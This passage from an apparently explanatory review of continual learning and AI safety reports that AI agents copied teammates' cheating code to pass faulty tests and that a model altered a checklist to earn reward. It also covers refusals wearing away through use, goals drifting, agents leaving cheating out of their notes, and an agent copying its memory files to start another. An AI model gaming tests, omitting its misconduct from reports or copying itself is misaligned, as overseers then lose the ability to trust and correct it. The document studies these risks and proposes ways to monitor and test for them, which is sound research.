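The result in the second row can't be due to agents learning a method of cheating, because those agents had seen no cheat. The third row shows that approval matters even when the method stays the same. But 68% is still very high for a cheat recorded as penalised, so permission can't be the whole explanation. Seeing honest teammates fail also led 14% of agents to cheat, compared with none of those with an empty record. The agents who saw these failures had learned that honest code would fail, but they had not seen a cheat or any approval of one.

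One result does not fit the permission explanation well. When agents working alone saw a short piece of cheating code, whether it came from an unnamed source or from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters. The details of the code clearly matter, and approval may matter more when agents see a full team record.

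Warnings from honest teammates are also relevant here, because a warning doesn't make a cheat any harder to copy. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Approval seems to have influenced the agents more than the warning did.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same method and the same approval as the other models but never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally immune.

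If agents pick up a method, it should carry over to a new problem when it works there and they can still remember it or read about it, whereas permission should carry over as long as they think they are in the same kind of team. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

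Most of the effect therefore depended on having the earlier conversation in context. That conversation usually included the agent's own cheating as well as its teammate's, so the agent may have been continuing its earlier behaviour. Alternatively, the notes may have left out the cheating method. Giving fresh agents an explicit account of the method, with and without a sign of approval, would help to distinguish these explanations.

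A way of cheating can also outlast any one agent's memory if others keep passing it on. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest unlabelled submissions of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents copied the planted agent's cheating, so the spread of cheating can depend heavily on the task.

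## How can developers test and steer a learner they did not design?

GPT-4o-mini altered the checklist to earn its reward, but only when it could see an earlier low score and try again. A developer who tested only separate attempts would have concluded that the model doesn't cheat on this task.

### What an ordinary test leaves out

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's output as a draw from

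$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

Here x is the current input, and z is everything the system carries over from its past by turn t of session s, such as the earlier conversation and any stored notes. A typical benchmark varies x and leaves z at its starting value. This would be enough if z never changed, but z changes as an inner learner runs, so the benchmark covers only a small part of the learner's possible behaviour.

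The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but testing can still be feasible if many of them leave the learner in the same state. After ten tosses, the coin predictor has 1,024 possible histories but only eleven possible states, one for each possible number of heads, so eleven tests cover every history. This works because somebody has proved which histories are equivalent. Nobody can do that for a language model, and two long conversations that look alike to a tester might leave it in states that lead to different behaviour.

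Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of *continual learning*, meaning learning that goes on after release:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | The contents of the current session | Until the session ends | A long chat |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory, an agent's notes |
| Parameter-based | The weights or other parameters | Across sessions | Weight updates from use, still mainly a research topic |

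They also list five ways in which such learning can go wrong:

- Safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, wears away.
- A change in one tendency affects an unrelated one. When a developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality, for example, the model began to mention goblins more often.
- The system gets better in one domain and worse in others.
- An improvement in one ability unexpectedly improves another, possibly a dangerous one.
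- Abilities decline after many turns or sessions.

Only the first and last have direct support from in-context learning in current models. The evidence for the others comes from ordinary training and fine-tuning, so saying that they will also occur when systems learn from use is an extrapolation.

### Testing whole histories

Developers can't feasibly repeat their tests after every change when each user's copy changes in its own way. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing *trajectories*, or how a system's behaviour changes as it gains experience. Before release, testers would run many copies through long simulated histories. Some would follow a script, some would come from simulated users who react to the system, and some would depend on what the system chose to do next. At intervals, the testers would pause the learning, run their usual tests, and then resume.

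Developers could then use the records to train a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts how a system's behaviour will change from its current state and what it is about to read. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for when a model adopts a persona is an early example. Testers would also need to measure learning separately from initial ability, since a model can score well without learning anything. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this and then checks whether the improvement survives a change in the environment.

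Two problems could defeat the plan. The first is that small differences can grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasting. If the gap between two states grows by 10% at every step, a gap of 0.001 reaches 1 after 73 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 24 steps.

The other problem is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its history. If one history in a thousand leads to a bad pattern, 1,000 random test runs will miss it 37% of the time, whereas an attacker can search for such a history.

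Nobody yet knows how serious these problems are in current systems, and Pacchiardi and colleagues did no experiments of their own. They suggest that developers choose learning rules that avoid the problems. One candidate is a *contractive* rule, which brings different states closer together at every step. If each step shrinks a gap by 10%, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. Such a system is predictable because its distant past hardly affects it, but this also means it can't retain much of what it learned long ago.

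### When the weights keep changing

Stored notes lengthen the history a model reads but leave the model unchanged, whereas weight updates after release change the model itself. Barez (2026), in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, most of them for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

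The same weights hold a model's abilities and its safety training, so new learning can overwrite either. Repairs are also harder than with a document store, because a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights. If developers retest constantly, a system that learns from everything it encounters may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

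Barez suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version evaluators tested, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. None of these measures is fully developed. In January 2026, Barez wrote that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) show what an architecture for such learning might look like. In their view, a standard transformer learns at two extreme speeds after training, since attention responds to every new word piece while the other layers never change. They add blocks that update at speeds in between. The more often a block updates, the faster it adapts and the less it retains. If one block updates every 512 word pieces and another every 2,048, a text of 8,192 pieces changes the first block 16 times and the second four times.

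Their full architecture, Hope, combines these blocks with a memory that learns how to change itself. In one test, models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Kalamang and Manchu, from material in their context. When the languages came one after the other, an ordinary model lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results when it learned each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues say forgetting is still not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something.

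This design gives developers some control over an inner learner, because they choose which blocks can change, how often, and by what inner loss. In one variant, a fast block returns to its trained starting point at the end of its context, so what it learned there doesn't persist. But these choices don't determine what a block learns from a given text. Behrouz and colleagues also want a block to be able to recover lost knowledge from a slower one. That helps prevent forgetting, but it might also bring back a harmful lesson that someone had removed.

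### Can goals change after release?

Until now, safety training and testing have come at the end of a model's development, so no later learning could undo them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post from the research group Aether, calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning removes it, since the model would keep learning while in use. Continual learning also weakens the practice of removing dangerous material from training data, because the model could learn it later.

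The post describes three ways goals might change. First, a job might reward something the model's developers would not have chosen, much as people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time. Second, a model might change its goals by reflecting on them. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and might resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. That conclusion disappears when an ordinary chat ends, but a model with lasting memory could keep it. Third, goals might spread through shared memory. Goals that involve influencing future copies would have an advantage, because a model with such goals has a reason to pass them on.

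The first way has the most experimental support. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks with reliable tests made Qwen3 8B follow false tests far more often, and this was ordinary training under the developers' control. The case for reflection rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same series, acknowledges that agents may reflect only on their strategies, or that their original training may give them motives good enough to survive reflection.

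Lasting memory could also help overseers. The first post points out that memories in plain language give them something to inspect besides a model's reasoning and actions. One commenter suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is probably a richer sign of its values than its outputs, and harder to fake. The commenter also thought that an agent and its overseer could improve together, and asked why the post had left out the risk that an agent seizes control of its own reward. The authors agreed that they should have mentioned this risk but considered it less central.

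The suggestion about memory seems too optimistic for an agent that knows people read its notes. An agent can also leave things out of its notes without intending to deceive. In Vaid's experiments, fresh agents picked up little of the cheating from handover notes, perhaps because the notes left out the method. An overseer who read only those notes might have missed the cheating too.

### Narrower tasks and built-in optimisers

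One way to steer an inner learner is to make training less likely to produce a powerful one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested doing this by building many specialised systems instead of a single general one. In their toy model, run-time optimisation is less useful when a system faces fewer kinds of situation.

Narrow training produces specialized models, like those in Goddard and colleagues' experiments, which lack the general ability that makes a language model useful. It also doesn't ensure that a model learns the right goal. The hypothetical agent that followed a flashing light was trained on only one kind of bandit, which never separated the light from the reward.

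Developers can build an optimiser into the system so that training is less likely to produce one. For instance, they could combine a hand-written search algorithm with a network trained separately to predict reward. They would then know which part of the system represents the objective, although the network's predictions could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

The clearest examples for learning from context are MesaNet, whose layers solve a fitting problem by design, and Hope, whose memories minimise a squared error. Both have been competitive with transformers in some respects but are worse at looking up facts. Behrouz and colleagues report that Hope averages 40.4 on six tests of recall from context, compared with 47.2 for a transformer. When models had to find one of several marked items in a text of 16,000 word pieces, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and the transformer 61.4%.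 A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention reached 60.8%, so the multi-speed blocks did not cause the gap.

Hope outperformed the transformer on language and common-sense tests, averaging 58.0 against 53.4 with 1.3 billion weights. Any loss of capability therefore depends on the task. It is also uncertain how much control developers gain, because the rest of the network can still learn algorithms that nobody chose.

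### Limits on memory

Resetting a model's memory is the simplest way to undo what it has learned in use. The bandit in which one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25% shows what this costs. These are the average rewards over 100 pulls for the agent that follows the reward and the one that follows the light, after the light has come to favour the wrong arm:

| Memory reset | Follows the reward | Follows the light |
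|---|---|---|
| Never | 74 | 26 |
| Every 10 pulls | 66 | 34 |
| After every pull | 50 | 50 |

Resets make every learner worse, which limits the harm a bad one can do. They also leave the wrong goal in place, because it is in the weights, so the agent starts to follow the light again after each reset. They work better against behaviour that a model has picked up from its context. Vaid's fresh agents, for example, started without the earlier conversation and cheated only slightly more often than agents with no such history.

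Selective editing would preserve more of what a model has learned. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends that agents store their lasting memories as plain text, which people can read, correct and roll back. Even lessons that would normally go into the weights can be stored as text. In a method by Biddulph and Carroll, a second model reads a batch of answers with their rewards and rewrites the first model's instructions, so anyone can read the new strategy. But this method performs worse than reinforcement learning on the weights, and a single prompt may be too small to hold everything a model needs to know.

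Text also has a security drawback. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent can copy them to start another agent like itself without stealing any weights.

For models whose weights do change, developers could skip any update based on an output that a monitor rejected. They could also keep the version that passed the tests and revert to it once the total divergence between its choices and the updated model's exceeded a set limit. The Aether post proposes the second method as an untested idea. A tight limit would keep the system close to what evaluators saw, but would also block much useful learning.

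### Choosing what the learner expects

The task distribution determines an inner learner's prior, so developers can try to change the prior by changing the tasks. In theory, this barely worsens predictions on ordinary sequences. Suppose that 1% of training sequences come from an unusual task that the model ought to recognise. By the earlier bound, an ideal predictor then loses at most 0.015 bits more on each ordinary sequence than one trained without the unusual task. It needs at most about 6.6 bits to identify the unusual task when it occurs, whereas a predictor trained without it might not adapt at all.

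The CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin and the corrupted tests in Qwen3 8B's training suggest that this can work in practice.

However, developers first have to think of the right unusual cases, and real training doesn't always find the ideal predictor. As with the misleading light, a few unusual cases may change the average reward too little for training to correct the agent. A larger share of unusual cases gives a stronger signal, but if the total amount of training is fixed, it leaves less for ordinary cases and could make the model worse at common tasks.

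If a model's weights keep changing after release, the effects of good initial training may not last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of *character training*, which teaches a model to keep a stable set of values, each day before the model is redeployed. This would make safety training the last step again, at least for a day, but it could also erase some of the useful things the model had learned.

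### Reading the memory state

Developers might also look directly at what a model has inferred. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. To predict well, an observer has to maintain a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. This is the posterior from the coin experiments, except that the hidden state can change during the sequence.

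With three hidden states, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one process, the theory predicted that these points would form a fractal, and a linear projection of the transformer's activations closely reproduced the fractal. However, the hidden process generated all of the training data, and such data is very different from natural language.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, made the test more realistic. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each word piece, the direction stayed the same with probability 95% and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A transformer with 110 million weights then trained on the text, with no information about the directions. The exact belief that direction j is active follows

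$$b_t(j) \;\propto\; \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where T is the chance of changing from direction i to direction j, and P is the probability that Gemma, pushed in direction j, writes the next word piece.

A linear probe of the trained transformer explained 49% of the variation in these exact beliefs. It identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact calculation and 12.5% for guessing. However, a probe of a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, explained 41% on the same test documents. Most of the first probe's success therefore required only that the transformer recognise the eight directions. The remaining 8 points probably arose because the first transformer had learned the ring, since the difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first change, where having learned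 the ring doesn't help.

Reading a model's memory takes computing time but doesn't make the model less capable. The difficulty is knowing what to look for. Jerpelea had planted the hidden variable and could calculate the right beliefs, but a developer who suspects an unwanted goal has no known answer to check against. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To show that it does, developers have to change the information and see whether the model's behavior changes, as with the edits to the Sokoban agent's plans.

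Barez proposes a more limited use. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of weight updates and might notice damage before the behaviour changed. But no mature methods exist yet for tracking features as a model learns.

Knowing what a learner believes also doesn't establish its goals. While the light and the reward always coincide, the two bandit agents could hold the same running score in memory, and no probe of that score could tell them apart. Testers would have to make the light and the reward occur separately, then see which one the score follows.
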